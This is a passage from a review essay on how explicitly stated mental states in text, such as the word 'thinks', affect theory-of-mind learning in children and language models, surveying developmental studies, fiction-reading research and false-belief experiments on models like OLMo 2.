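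Each thought appeared at random before or after its passage. The model learned to produce the thought and use it as input for predicting the passage when the thought came first, and to infer the thought as a target from the passage when it came second. Special markers separated the thoughts from the original text.

The training text came from a collection of mathematical web pages. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model trained with thoughts scored 25.4%, compared with 5.7% for a model trained repeatedly on the same pages without thoughts. A model trained on a much larger amount of new mathematical text scored 11.2%, and one trained on pages rewritten to include reasoning in the text itself scored 19.4%. Ruan and colleagues also tested the models on school arithmetic and on science and technology questions, but not on theory of mind.

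Later studies were larger but used similar tests. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a generated analysis after each document and trained eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Their model scored 50.1% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 19.2% for a model trained without the analyses, although it had seen only about a third as many original documents. Their other tests covered maths, code and general knowledge. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) added generated thoughts to text in a stage between pretraining and post-training, then rewarded the model for thoughts that a second model judged useful.

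It is less clear whether such thoughts make ordinary text easier to predict. Ruan and colleagues saw no improvement on mathematical web text, but *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that inserting thoughts into documents improved prediction of new text more than rephrasing the documents did. Part of this gain may come from the stronger model that wrote the thoughts, since they contain some of its knowledge.

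*REER-PT* (2026) keeps only the annotations that make the original continuation easier to predict. The resulting model gained up to 2.07 percentage points on several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. This filter would need care with stories, because it could keep annotations that reveal a character's next action without explaining it. For example, "Anna is about to open the drawer" makes the next sentence at least as easy to predict as a statement of her belief does.

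### Hidden states behind speech and action

A few studies apply the same idea to people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to predict the next turn in everyday conversations. Their formula sums the probability of a reply over the thoughts that might lead to it, just as the formula for Anna's action sums over her possible beliefs. The model writes a thought before each reply, and training rewards thoughts that make the real reply more likely, without specifying what they should be about.

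This raised the average log-probability of the real replies to −1.24, compared with −1.72 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. The difference was much smaller when two people compared 100 of the model's replies with the real ones. They preferred the model's reply 49.75% of the time, against 47.25% after ordinary fine-tuning. The useful thoughts may have been about what the speakers wanted, or about the topic or the style.

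Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MindZero* that next-word prediction does not explicitly teach a model to infer the causes of behaviour, because it only goes from what has happened to what comes next. In their method, a model watches someone act and writes down several guesses about the person's goals or beliefs, with a probability for each. It earns a reward when its guesses make the observed actions likely and are plausible in themselves, and a bonus for keeping several possibilities open.

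The model is not given the correct mental states during this training. Afterward, a model with four billion parameters guessed people's goals in a simulated household well enough to help them finish tasks 19.1% faster, compared with 2.3% before training. With 12 human participants, the speedup rose from 2.6% to 19.7%.

So a model can learn to state mental states accurately enough to be useful without labelled examples of them. This does not show that it could have done so without ever reading a stated belief or goal, because it had already been pretrained on ordinary text. In the household tasks, a second language model also supplied p(b | c, m) by judging how well each guess explained the actions. A model learning from text alone would have to learn p(b | c, m) from that text.

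In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same two terms that apply to a story with a stated belief. Here c is the conversation so far, m is a description of the speakers' mental states, and b is the next thing to say. The models wrote their own training examples, and the researchers kept those that led to successful simulated conversations. They also trained versions on only one of the two terms. The scores below are averages for relationships, knowledge gained and goals reached in 14 difficult social scenarios, judged by GPT-5-mini.

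| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 3.35 | 2.58 |
| None, but writes mental states before speaking | 3.45 | 4.18 | 3.15 |
| What to say only | 3.52 | 3.83 | 3.13 |
| Mental states only | 3.73 | 4.34 | 3.48 |
| Both | 4.00 | 4.48 | 4.10 |

Training on both mental states and what to say worked best for all three models. But unlike the version trained only on what to say, the versions trained on mental states also wrote them down during the test. A fairer way to measure the effect of training on mental states is to compare these versions with untrained models that also wrote them down, and the gain was then only 0.16 to 0.33 points. By the same comparison, training on mental states alone lowered Llama's score from 4.41 to 4.22 on the full set of 90 scenarios. The researchers also selected training examples by whether the speakers reached their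 goals, so an example with a wrong guess about someone's mind could be included if the conversation went well.

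## What stated mental states teach children and adult readers

Psychologists have compared the effects on children of stories that name mental states and stories that don't, but nobody appears to have made the same comparison in pretraining a language model. Joan Peskin and Janet Astington published the closest experiment in 2004. Two groups of kindergarten children listened to picture books. One group heard texts with added words such as "think" and "know". The other heard texts without these words, but still had to grasp the characters' different perspectives to follow the story.

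The children who heard the added words started using more of them, but understood them no better than the other group. The children who heard the plainer texts did better at explaining false beliefs, such as saying why someone looks in the wrong place. Peskin and Astington suggested that children learn more from working out a character's perspective than from hearing it named. Similarly, a language model trained on text full of "thinks" will write "thinks" more often, whether or not it has become better at inferring beliefs.

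Leaving things unsaid can also prompt children to supply the words themselves. In *Encouraging use of complex language in preschoolers*, 34 children aged three and four heard either simple stories or stories that required more inference, twice a week for six weeks. Those who heard the more demanding stories used more complex language during the readings, including more mental verbs. However, the adult's comments also differed between the two groups, and the study measured vocabulary and storytelling but did not test children's understanding of false beliefs.

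### The complement-clause hypothesis

Other researchers think that sentences like "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" give children something they could not easily get from behaviour. The words after "thinks" form a complement clause, an embedded clause that carries the content of a thought or a statement. The whole sentence can be true when the complement clause is false. Most other embedded clauses must be true for the whole sentence to be true, as in "Anna is cross because the keys are in the drawer".

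Jill and Peter de Villiers proposed in 2000 that complement clauses give children a format for representing false beliefs. If so, children should master these clauses before they pass false belief tasks. Consistent with this, Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers reported in 2002 that children's understanding of complement clauses at about three years and eight months predicted their false belief scores four months later.

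However, the two tests were very similar. The grammar test included questions like "What did she think she bought?" and the false belief test included "What did you think was in the box?" A child who cannot follow that kind of question will fail both. Most early studies had this problem, so their results could mean either that grammar helps children think about beliefs or only that it helps them understand the examiner.

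The best-known summary of the field, published by Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack in 2007, combined 104 studies of children under seven. Scores on false belief tasks correlated at 0.35 with the number of words children understood and at 0.66 with their memory for complement clauses, though overlap between the tests probably accounts for part of the second correlation. Earlier language ability predicted later false belief scores more strongly than earlier false belief scores predicted later language ability.

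Deaf children provide evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of the questions. Those with hearing parents often see little fluent sign language at home. Brenda Schick and coworkers found in 2007 that these children were late to understand false beliefs, even on tasks that needed very little language, but that deaf children of signing parents were not. In Nicaragua, deaf adults who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language produced few signs for mental states and did not show that they understood false beliefs. Their understanding improved as their language developed over the next two years.

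This is strong evidence that language matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stated beliefs, because a child without a shared language also misses explanations, arguments, jokes and most of what people say to each other about events. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* distinguishes three explanations of the link between complement clauses and false belief reasoning. Children who use these clauses may simply have better language in general. They may hear more conversation about minds and learn from its content. Or the grammar itself may help them keep two versions of the world in mind and choose between them, which is the only explanation that makes the sentence structure essential.

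### Training children on the sentences

Experimenters can test these explanations by training children on particular kinds of sentences. In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained three groups of English-speaking children aged three and four. One group practised reporting what someone had said, one practised false belief tasks, and one practised relative clauses, which are embedded clauses that describe a person or thing. Only the first two groups improved on false belief tasks.

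This is weaker evidence for complement clauses than it looks, because the training contained few of them. In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues point out that most of the reports used direct speech, as in "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'" They counted only two genuine complement clauses in the training. If the children learned something from the reports, it may have been that people say untrue things.

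*The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (Lohmann and Tomasello, 2003) describes a German experiment that tested the effects of the sentences and the situations separately. Three-year-olds received three training sessions, some of which used deceptive objects such as a candle that looks like an apple.

| What the children saw | What the adult said | Did false belief scores improve? |
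|---|---|---|
| Deceptive objects | Very little | No |
| Deceptive objects | Talk that shifted between what an object seemed to be and what it was, without mental-state words | Yes |
| Ordinary objects | Complement clauses | Yes |
| Deceptive objects | The same shifting talk, with complement clauses | Yes, the most |

Seeing a deceptive object did not help children unless someone talked about it, but the talk did not have to name a mental state. Calling the same object first an apple and then a candle produced some improvement, and adding complement clauses produced more. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues note a flaw here too, because children in the group without mental-state words apparently heard "Let's hear what he says", which contains a complement clause, 16 times.

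In *Labelling Improves False Belief Understanding*, Serrat Sellabona, Rostan Sánchez and colleagues found that talking about deceptive objects helped 104 Spanish children aged about three and a half, as did labelling the objects, but complement clauses about ordinary objects did not. This last result conflicts with Lohmann and Tomasello's on the case that would matter most for a training corpus, where a sentence states a belief but nothing in the scene makes that belief interesting.

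In Alice Gola's 2012 study, children overheard sentences with mental verbs. They improved on false belief questions if the sentences were about what "you" or "he" thinks, but not if they were about what "I" think. This would fit Holger Diessel and Michael Tomasello's 2001 argument that young children treat "I think" much like "maybe". Mothers also often use the phrase when they are sure, as in "I think you've had enough peas for now". But Gola's study had only 12 children per group and three false belief questions. The group that heard about other people also heard a greater variety of sentences, and the test questions resembled the ones in their training.

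### A stricter test

Boeg Thomsen and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They randomly assigned 76 three-year-olds from nurseries in Lancaster and Manchester to three groups. Over the same few weeks, every child handled a banana-shaped bar of soap, guessed which animal was behind a hole in a page, and helped a doll look for hidden objects. The first guess was wrong in half the scenes and right in the other half, so children could not simply learn to expect the opposite of reality.

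The three groups differed only in what the adult said. The first heard "That's a tiger", the second "I think that that's a tiger" and the third "He thinks that that's a tiger". The false belief questions before and after training contained no complement clauses. This experiment comes about as close as any to varying only whether someone states a belief.

Across all three groups, children got an average of 1.97 of five questions right before training and 2.29 after it. Children trained with "I think" sentences improved more than those trained with simple sentences (p = 0.02). Children trained with "he thinks" sentences did not improve reliably more than the simple-sentence group (p = 0.16). The "I think" and "he thinks" groups did not differ reliably from each other.

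Boeg Thomsen and colleagues call this strong support for a causal effect of complement clauses, but the estimated effect depends heavily on how well a child already handled such clauses. Their statistical model gives the "I think" group an advantage of 0.35 per question, where a change from wrong to right counts as 1. This advantage shrinks by about 0.03 for every point a child scored beforehand on a 32-point test of complement clauses. If the model used raw scores, as the published coefficients suggest, 0.35 is the advantage for a child who scored zero, and the advantage for the average child, who scored nearly 10, is about 0.06, or 0.3 of a correct answer across the five-question test.

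The final model also covered only 64 children, because some had missing scores on other tests, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The result is good evidence that stated beliefs can help children who have barely begun to understand such sentences, but weak evidence that they help three-year-olds in general.

An exploratory follow-up analysis suggests that "he thinks" sentences may help later. Children who did poorly on the most advanced complement clauses gained more from training with these sentences than from training with simple ones. If it holds, this result would help explain why earlier studies disagreed about "I" and "he".

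*Do complement clauses really support false-belief reasoning?* reports on 45 children whom much the same team tested at around three years old and again six months later. The tests included false-belief questions that avoided complement clauses. For every ten extra points a child scored on the first complement-clause test, the odds of answering a later false-belief question correctly were about 1.6 times as high. Understanding the difference between "he thinks" and "he knows" made a separate contribution to false-belief performance. Influence also ran the other way, as children who did better on false beliefs at the start went on to do better with complement clauses.

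So children seem to use what they already understand about minds to make sense of sentences about minds. The study was small, and the researchers estimated that it had only a 53–67% chance of detecting effects of the size it found for each of these three links. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* similarly describes a wider literature in which language and theory of mind influence each other, with a stronger effect from language to theory of mind.

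### Evidence from Chinese and German

If sentence structure is what helps children understand false beliefs, any verb that takes a complement clause should help. This is easy to check in German, which uses the same structure for wanting as for thinking. For example, "Mutter will, dass Andreas ins Bett geht" literally means "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed". Josef Perner and coworkers found in 2003 that German children understand such sentences about wanting well before those about thinking or saying, and that this early understanding is not developmentally linked to understanding false beliefs.

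The Cantonese verb *ji5wai4* and the Mandarin verb *yi3wei2* both mean roughly "falsely think", and English has no equivalent verb. A listener who hears one of them learns that someone holds a belief and that it is probably wrong. English "think" is non-factive, meaning that it doesn't imply that the belief is true, but it doesn't signal a mistake either. "Know" is factive, because one can only know what is true.

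Him Cheung and coworkers tested Cantonese-speaking children on several of these verbs in 2009. Understanding "falsely think" best predicted false belief scores after the researchers controlled for age, general language and non-verbal intelligence. Understanding complement clauses with "say" did not improve the prediction. In a 2014 training study by Mo and coworkers, Mandarin-speaking children improved at understanding false beliefs but not complement clauses.

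De Villiers responds that Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so Chinese grammar does not distinguish a clause that can be true or false ("he thinks she's left") from one that cannot ("he wants her to leave"). English grammar does, so English-speaking children may learn from sentence structure what Chinese-speaking children learn from the verb. On either view, the useful information is that a belief can differ from the facts, and languages convey it in different ways.

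The number of complement clauses in a training corpus is therefore a poor measure of what the text could teach. One sentence that contrasts a thought with reality may teach more than several that only name a thought. Consistent with this, *Mind what mother says* found that children's scores correlated with how often their mothers explained or contrasted thoughts. In a 2008 training study, Lu and coworkers encouraged Mandarin-speaking children to talk about what other people were doing, with no emphasis on mental verbs, and the children's false belief scores rose.

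### Why the findings differ

Peskin and Astington found that adding "think" and "know" did not help children understand beliefs, but several training studies found that sentences with such verbs did help. The difference may be partly due to how much the children already knew. In the English experiment by Boeg Thomsen and colleagues, children who were good at complement clauses beforehand gained more from simple sentences than weaker children did. The coefficients of the statistical model imply that "I think" sentences lose their advantage at a score of about 12 out of 32. Kindergarten children are usually four or five and understand such sentences easily, so the children in Peskin and Astington's study may have learned more from working out a character's belief than from being told it.

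This explanation is only a guess, since it compares two studies that used different tests and different children, and the point at which the advantage disappears is imprecise. If it is right, stated beliefs should help beginners, and the benefit should shrink or reverse as learners become able to infer beliefs themselves.

The studies also measured different skills. Peskin and Astington's plainer texts helped children explain false beliefs, while the training studies mostly asked children to predict what someone would do or to remember their own earlier beliefs. A child could learn from "He thinks the socks are in the piano" that thoughts can be wrong without learning to explain how someone came to have a wrong one.

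Studies also differ in the conversation children have with an adult, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the mental-state words. *Impact of Teacher's Mental State Talk on Young Children's Theory of Mind* reports that Chinese preschoolers whose teachers talked more about mental states later outperformed a comparison group that had started at the same level. The study was a quasi-experiment, and teachers who talk about thoughts also ask about them and respond to what children say. In *Picture book reading improves children's learning understanding* (2024), teachers in two of four classrooms combined books rich in mental-state words with eight weeks of intensive discussion, so the study cannot show which of the two had an effect.

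The form of the talk may also matter. Children did better on false-belief tasks when their mothers used mental verbs in questions, and worse when the verbs came in statements. This is a correlation, and mothers may ask more questions of children who can answer them. But unlike a statement, a question such as "Where do you think he'll look?" makes a child commit to an answer before hearing the right one.

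### Adults who read fiction

Adults already understand false beliefs, so researchers test whether reading can improve their theory of mind further. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano claimed in *Science* in 2013 that even brief reading can. In five experiments, people who had just read short passages of literary fiction scored higher on tests of theory of mind than people who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Kidd and Castano attributed this to literary fiction leaving readers to fill in what its characters think and feel. If that explanation were right, it would be evidence for leaving mental states implicit in text.

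The finding has not held up well. Maria Eugenia Panero and coworkers pooled data from 792 people in 2016 and found no advantage for literary fiction. Dalya Samur and coworkers also found no advantage in four experiments with about a thousand people. In 2018, a large project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce the result.

Meta-analyses find a small benefit from reading fiction in general. In 2018, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments and found an effect on social cognition of 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who has read fiction scores higher than about 56% of those who have not. In 2024, Lena Wimmer and coworkers found a similar effect, 0.14, across more experiments and a wider range of mental abilities. They also found that people who read more fiction over their lives score slightly higher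 on cognitive tests (a correlation of 0.16), but the link was stronger for verbal and general abilities than for empathy and theory of mind.

These averages compare fiction with other activities, without separating texts by how explicitly they state mental states. Even the literary and popular passages that Kidd and Castano compared differed in style, subject and difficulty as well as explicitness. Their main test was also a doubtful measure of reasoning about beliefs. People look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind, which requires a good vocabulary for feelings but not keeping track of who saw what. The adult research therefore supports neither side much.

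### What carries over to language models

A three-year-old who hears "He thinks that's a banana" is looking at a person, an object and often a surprised face. The child has wanted things, been wrong and watched other people be wrong, so the sentence can direct attention to something the child has already experienced. A language model in pretraining has only the text, so any meaning "thinks" has for it must come from how the word relates to other words. Stated beliefs could therefore matter more for a model than for a child, or they could matter less because the model has no experience to connect them to.

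Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, used an older model, GPT-3, to estimate how much theory of mind can come from exposure to language alone. Their stories contained chains of up to seven mental states, such as Megan knowing that Stephen doesn't know what Elaine knows. The 117 students whose answers they analysed scored above chance at every depth. GPT-3 did about as well as the students up to four levels and then fell behind. It remained almost perfect on equally deep questions about non-mental relations, such as who owns what, so the length of the chains alone does not explain the drop. Jones and colleagues concluded that people probably draw on something beyond the statistics of language.

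By the age of four, a child has heard perhaps tens of millions of words, while current models train on trillions. A few hundred extra sentences in an experiment can make up a noticeable share of a child's experience with "think". A model's training data already contains the verb an immense number of times, in novels, court reports and forum arguments, so a few more examples are unlikely to teach it that beliefs can be false. The children's studies are therefore more relevant to the earliest part of a model's training, or to small models trained on small corpora, than to a finished model.

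Models also learn differently from children, because they have to predict a stated belief that a child can simply hear. A belief stated after the events therefore works a little like a mother's question. Peskin and Astington worry that stating a belief spares the listener the effort of inferring it. For models, this worry applies less to the belief itself than to what the character does next.

The pattern across ages suggests an experiment that nobody seems to have tried on models. Researchers could train one model on stories that state beliefs and then on stories that imply them, and train a second model on the same stories in the reverse order. If models resemble children in this respect, the first model should be better at inferring false beliefs that a story doesn't state.

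## How the word "thinks" changes models' answers

If writers mostly use "thinks" for beliefs that are false or in doubt, a model trained on their text could learn to treat the word as a sign of a mistake. Researchers can check for this without searching the training data by giving a model the same story with two different last sentences, one about what a character thinks and one about what the character does, and comparing the answers. Three studies from 2026 did this with the same stories, and all three found that the verb changes the answers.

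### The shared stories

The stories come from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023). In one of them, David puts some wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. Marta decides the wine should be colder and moves it to the fridge. In the false belief version, she does this while David is out buying snacks. In the true belief version, David watches her move it and then goes out. In both versions he comes home wanting the wine, and the story stops partway through its last sentence.

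| | "David goes to get the wine from the..." | "David thinks the wine is in the..." |
|---|---|---|
| David was out when Marta moved the wine | garage | garage |
| David watched Marta move the wine | fridge | fridge |

David leaves the house in both versions, so to pass, a model has to consider whether he left before or after the move, rather than assume that anyone who goes out doesn't know about it. The passages also balance the order in which they mention the locations, which matters because GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the 2022 study, favoured the start location when the story mentioned it first. Each cell of the table covers 48 of the 192 passages.

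For comparison, 1,156 people each read one passage and typed the missing word. Trott and colleagues discarded almost half of the answers, mostly because the person had failed a check question about where the object was at the start or at the end. The remaining 613 people were right 82.7% of the time, and later studies compare their models with this group. If Trott and colleagues had discarded only the answers that named neither location, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below the 74.5% that GPT-3 and the best open models reached, so people's lead over the models depends on which answers are discarded. The 82.7% figure is probably fairer, because most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that these people had not read the story.

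### A bias that people and models share

In the 2022 study, GPT-3 leaned towards the start location when the last sentence used "thinks" and towards the end location when that sentence described an action. Trott and colleagues tested this finding again in 2026 with 41 open-weight models from five families, and looked for the same bias in the human answers.

They fitted the same kind of statistical model to the people and to each language model. It uses what the character saw, the wording of the last sentence and the order of the locations to predict whether an answer names the start location. For people, the odds of naming the start location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after an action. The median language model showed almost the same effect, with the human effect at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. The language models varied widely, and for some the odds were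 slightly lower after "thinks".

The effect of what the character saw, however, was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. People named the start location much more often when the character had missed the move than when the character had watched it. Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from each model's log-odds for the same passages. Adding whether the character had missed the move improved the prediction for every model, so no model fully captured how people use that information. Even the closest model's log-odds accounted for only 26% of the variation in human answers between passages.

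The gap remained in larger models. In a separate test of seven models with up to 72 billion parameters, every model's answers changed depending on what the character had seen, but accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. All the models were also biased towards the start location after "thinks".

Text alone was therefore enough to teach many models to respond about as strongly as people do to the verb, but not to the events that should decide the answer. Trott and colleagues suggest that the verb is easier to learn about. If "X thinks P" often appears where P is false or uncertain, a model can learn the association from text, as long as it can also tell how likely P is to be true. To use David's absence, it may need a situation model, a representation of who was where, what moved and who moved it, and would then have to work out what David believes.

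### The cross-over

A bias towards the start location should raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this cross-over in their sample of 17 models. They studied it most closely in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. These are the percentages correct at the end of pretraining:

| Model size (parameters) | False belief, action | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | True belief, "thinks" |
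|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100 | 68.8 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 |

The 13-billion-parameter model shows the pattern most clearly. It scores 94% on false belief stories ending in "thinks", but only 19%, far below guessing, on true belief stories with the same ending. A tester who used only the false belief stories might conclude that the model tracks beliefs very well.

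Counting how often the model named the start location helps to separate its bias towards that location from its use of the story. After an action, the model named the start location in 26 of the 48 false belief passages and 5 of the 48 true belief passages, a gap of 21. After "thinks", it did so in 45 and 39 respectively, a gap of 6. "Thinks" made the model more likely to name the start location in both kinds of passage, and made its answers depend much less on what the character had seen.

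In the 7-billion-parameter model, the verb widened the gap instead, from 2 passages after an action to 12 after "thinks". After an action, this model named the object's real location almost every time. That preference was apparently strong enough to hide most of the model's sensitivity to what the character saw, and the verb weakened the preference. So naming a belief in a test question can either reveal or hide a model's ability, depending on which answer the model would otherwise favour.

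It is unclear whether the effect of the verb grows with model size. Trott and colleagues found that it did, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at every size. Within OLMo 2, the effect was largest at 13 billion parameters and smaller at 32 billion. The two studies used different models, and one predicted start-location answers while the other predicted correct answers.

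The exact percentages are also less certain than the pattern. The four scores for the 13-billion-parameter model average 64%, about ten points below what Trott and colleagues reported for OLMo 2 at this size. The two teams calculated word probabilities differently and may have used different saved copies of the model.

### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Linguists explain why "thinks" can suggest that a belief is wrong by contrasting it with "knows". "Know" is factive, so "David knows the wine is in the fridge" takes for granted that the wine is there, while "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" does not.

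*Presuppositions, implicatures, and contextual equivalence* (Marty and Romoli, 2021) describes Maximize Presupposition, a principle that Irene Heim proposed in 1991. If two sentences would add the same new information, speakers should choose the one that takes more for granted. Both sentences about David tell the listener that he believes the wine is in the fridge. If everyone already accepts that the wine is there, the speaker should say "knows". Choosing "thinks" suggests that the speaker had a reason to avoid "knows".

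Alxatib and Ðurović point out in *Neg-raising believe and Maximize Presupposition* that listeners can draw a weaker or a stronger conclusion from this. The weaker one is that the speaker does not take it for granted that the wine is in the fridge. The stronger one, called an anti-presupposition, is that the speaker believes it is not. The stronger conclusion makes sense when the speaker clearly knows where the wine is, because such a speaker would avoid "knows" only if David were wrong.

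The narrator of a false belief story knows where the wine is, having just described Marta putting it in the fridge. If David were right, the narrator could have written "David knows the wine is in the fridge". Writing "David thinks the wine is in the" instead suggests that he is wrong, which makes "garage" a more likely continuation. "David goes to get the wine from the" doesn't suggest this, because it doesn't involve a choice between "thinks" and "knows".

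A reader should still drop this inference when the story contradicts it. If David has just watched Marta move the wine to the fridge, "thinks" is a slightly odd word, but the correct answer is still the fridge. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrongly chose the start location in 39 of the 48 passages of this kind.

### How the effect develops during pretraining

OLMo 2's developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can trace when each ability appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the false belief task with BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. OLMo 2 scored above 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training data, but needed 12.5% to score above chance on the false belief task. Its grammar scores then stayed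 stable, while its belief scores continued to fluctuate.

A model can handle most English grammar long before it can answer questions about beliefs. The hypothesis that complement clauses help learners understand false beliefs could still be true, because grammar may be necessary but not sufficient. A model's average score across BLiMP's 67 types of grammatical contrast is also a poor measure of how well it handles complement clauses.

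*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examined how model size and the amount of training text interact. It compared three sizes of OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on far less text.

| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy on the belief task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 299 billion | At chance at every size |
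| OLMo 2, smallest | 1 billion | 4 trillion | No clear improvement |
| OLMo 2, larger two | 7 and 13 billion | 3.9 and 5 trillion | Improved late in pretraining |

A large model trained on too little text did no better than guessing, and a small model did not improve even with plenty of text. The two families differ in more than the amount of text, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. But the larger OLMo 2 models improved only late in pretraining, which supports the idea that they needed a lot of text. Rivière and colleagues place this improvement later than Kouwenhoven and colleagues do. The two teams sampled different checkpoints, and the scores fluctuate so much that the change is hard to date.

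The effect of "thinks" also appeared late. Towards the end of the first stage of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy suddenly dropped on true belief stories with "thinks" and rose on false belief stories that ended with an action. The start location is the wrong answer in the true belief stories and the right answer in the false belief stories, so a general shift towards answering with the start location could explain both changes, even if the model got no better at tracking beliefs.

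The figures for all four kinds of passage suggest that the model did improve. On average over the checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues sampled, the model named the start location after an action in 30% of false belief passages and 22% of true belief passages, a gap of 8 percentage points. By the end of pretraining, in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' table, this gap was 44 points. After "thinks", the gap went from 18 points to 13. The two studies used slightly different methods, so small differences between their figures mean little, but the growth from 8 to 44 is large and appears only in stories without "thinks". The model had become much better at using what characters saw, and the growing influence of "thinks" hid this improvement in the stories that used it.

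### Knowing the scene but not who knows what

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned the plain facts of each story. They added questions, written as unfinished sentences, about where the object was at the start and end, who put it in its first location, and who moved it.

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generally learned to answer questions about locations earlier and better than questions about beliefs, as one would expect if beliefs build on a situation model. It also learned to name the character who had moved the object, but when asked who had put the object in its original place, it tended to name the mover. In David's story, this would mean answering that Marta put the wine in the garage. Rewording the questions so that both used "put" did not remove the error.

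Rivière and colleagues argue that this makes the model's understanding of the story incoherent, because the two characters' different roles explain why they hold different beliefs. The error may matter less than they suggest. To predict that David will look in the garage, a model needs to represent that the wine was there when he left, but not necessarily who put it there.

In a further test that is harder to explain away, Rivière and colleagues kept each story the same but changed the name in the last sentence to that of the person who moved the object, as in "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the right answer is always the end location, the fridge. After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model on average gave the start location a higher probability than the end location. It also favoured the start location more when David had missed the move, although David's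 absence does not affect what Marta believes.

The model that did best on the false belief task was one of only two in the study to get the mover's beliefs wrong in this way. The other was the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters. Weaker models may have avoided the error just by favouring the object's real location, which is always the correct answer for the mover.

### What post-training changes

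Van Duijn and coworkers hypothesized in 2023 that training models to follow instructions should help them with theory of mind, because post-training rewards models for responding to what a user wants, much as human communication rewards people for taking each other's perspective into account. Kouwenhoven and colleagues later tested this by comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions and versions trained to reason.

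Models trained on instructions were more accurate overall than base models. They improved most on false belief stories that end with an action, where base models were weakest, so their cross-over was smaller. Reasoning models were also more accurate than base models on average, but their cross-over was larger. They did worse than expected on false beliefs after an action, and their accuracy on true beliefs also fell.

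The finding about reasoning models is tentative because it rests on only a few models from two families and the estimates are imprecise. The test also measures the probability of the next word, so these models answered without the written reasoning they would normally produce first. It therefore shows how reasoning training changed their immediate responses, which may differ from their answers after a long chain of reasoning.

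Rivière and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after each stage of post-training. Its accuracy on false beliefs after an action improved markedly, but its answers after "thinks" hardly changed. Post-training seems to have helped this model use what characters saw, while the verb still influenced its answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training lowered accuracy on true beliefs.

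Unfinished sentences may put instruction-trained models at a slight disadvantage, since these models normally answer questions. When Trott and colleagues put the last sentence into a question-and-answer format, the average accuracy of 21 such models rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

### Adding and removing a "think" vector

These comparisons show that the wording of the last sentence affects the answer, but not what happens inside the model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues investigated this in the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. At each layer of its network, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word of passages that differed only in their ending, and subtracted one set from the other:

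v = average of (activations after "thinks" − activations after an action)

They call v a "think" vector. While the model processed a new passage, they added this vector to its activations or subtracted it from them. For each story, they calculated v from the other 11, so that it could not contain information about that story's locations. The vector had the most effect in layers 10 to 12:

| Passage | Effect of adding v on accuracy | Effect of subtracting v on accuracy |
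|---|---|---|
| False belief, action | Rose | Fell |
| False belief, "thinks" | Fell | Fell |
| True belief, action | Fell | Rose |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Rose |

Adding the vector to a passage that ends with an action made the model behave more as if the passage had said "thinks". Subtracting it from a passage with "thinks" had the opposite effect. However, adding the vector to false belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing near its best on these passages, so adding the vector only disrupted it.

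This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and its answers changed in mostly predictable ways. But v may represent more than the verb. Unlike "thinks the wine is in the", "goes to get the wine from the" describes a movement, an intention to fetch something and a different relation to the place. A vector calculated from sentences with "thinks" and "says" would separate the effect of a mental-state verb from some of these differences.

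### An association or an inference about the speaker

The simplest reading of these results is that models have learned to associate "thinks" with false statements. The errors match the prediction from the worked example of selective reporting. But a model may associate "thinks" with the original location only in plots like the Sally-Anne story, which the 192 passages closely resemble. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no sign of the passages themselves in OLMo 2's training data.

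The models may instead be making a reasonable inference about why the narrator chose "thinks". People show a bias of about the same size, and the anti-presupposition gives them a good reason for it, which supports this reading.

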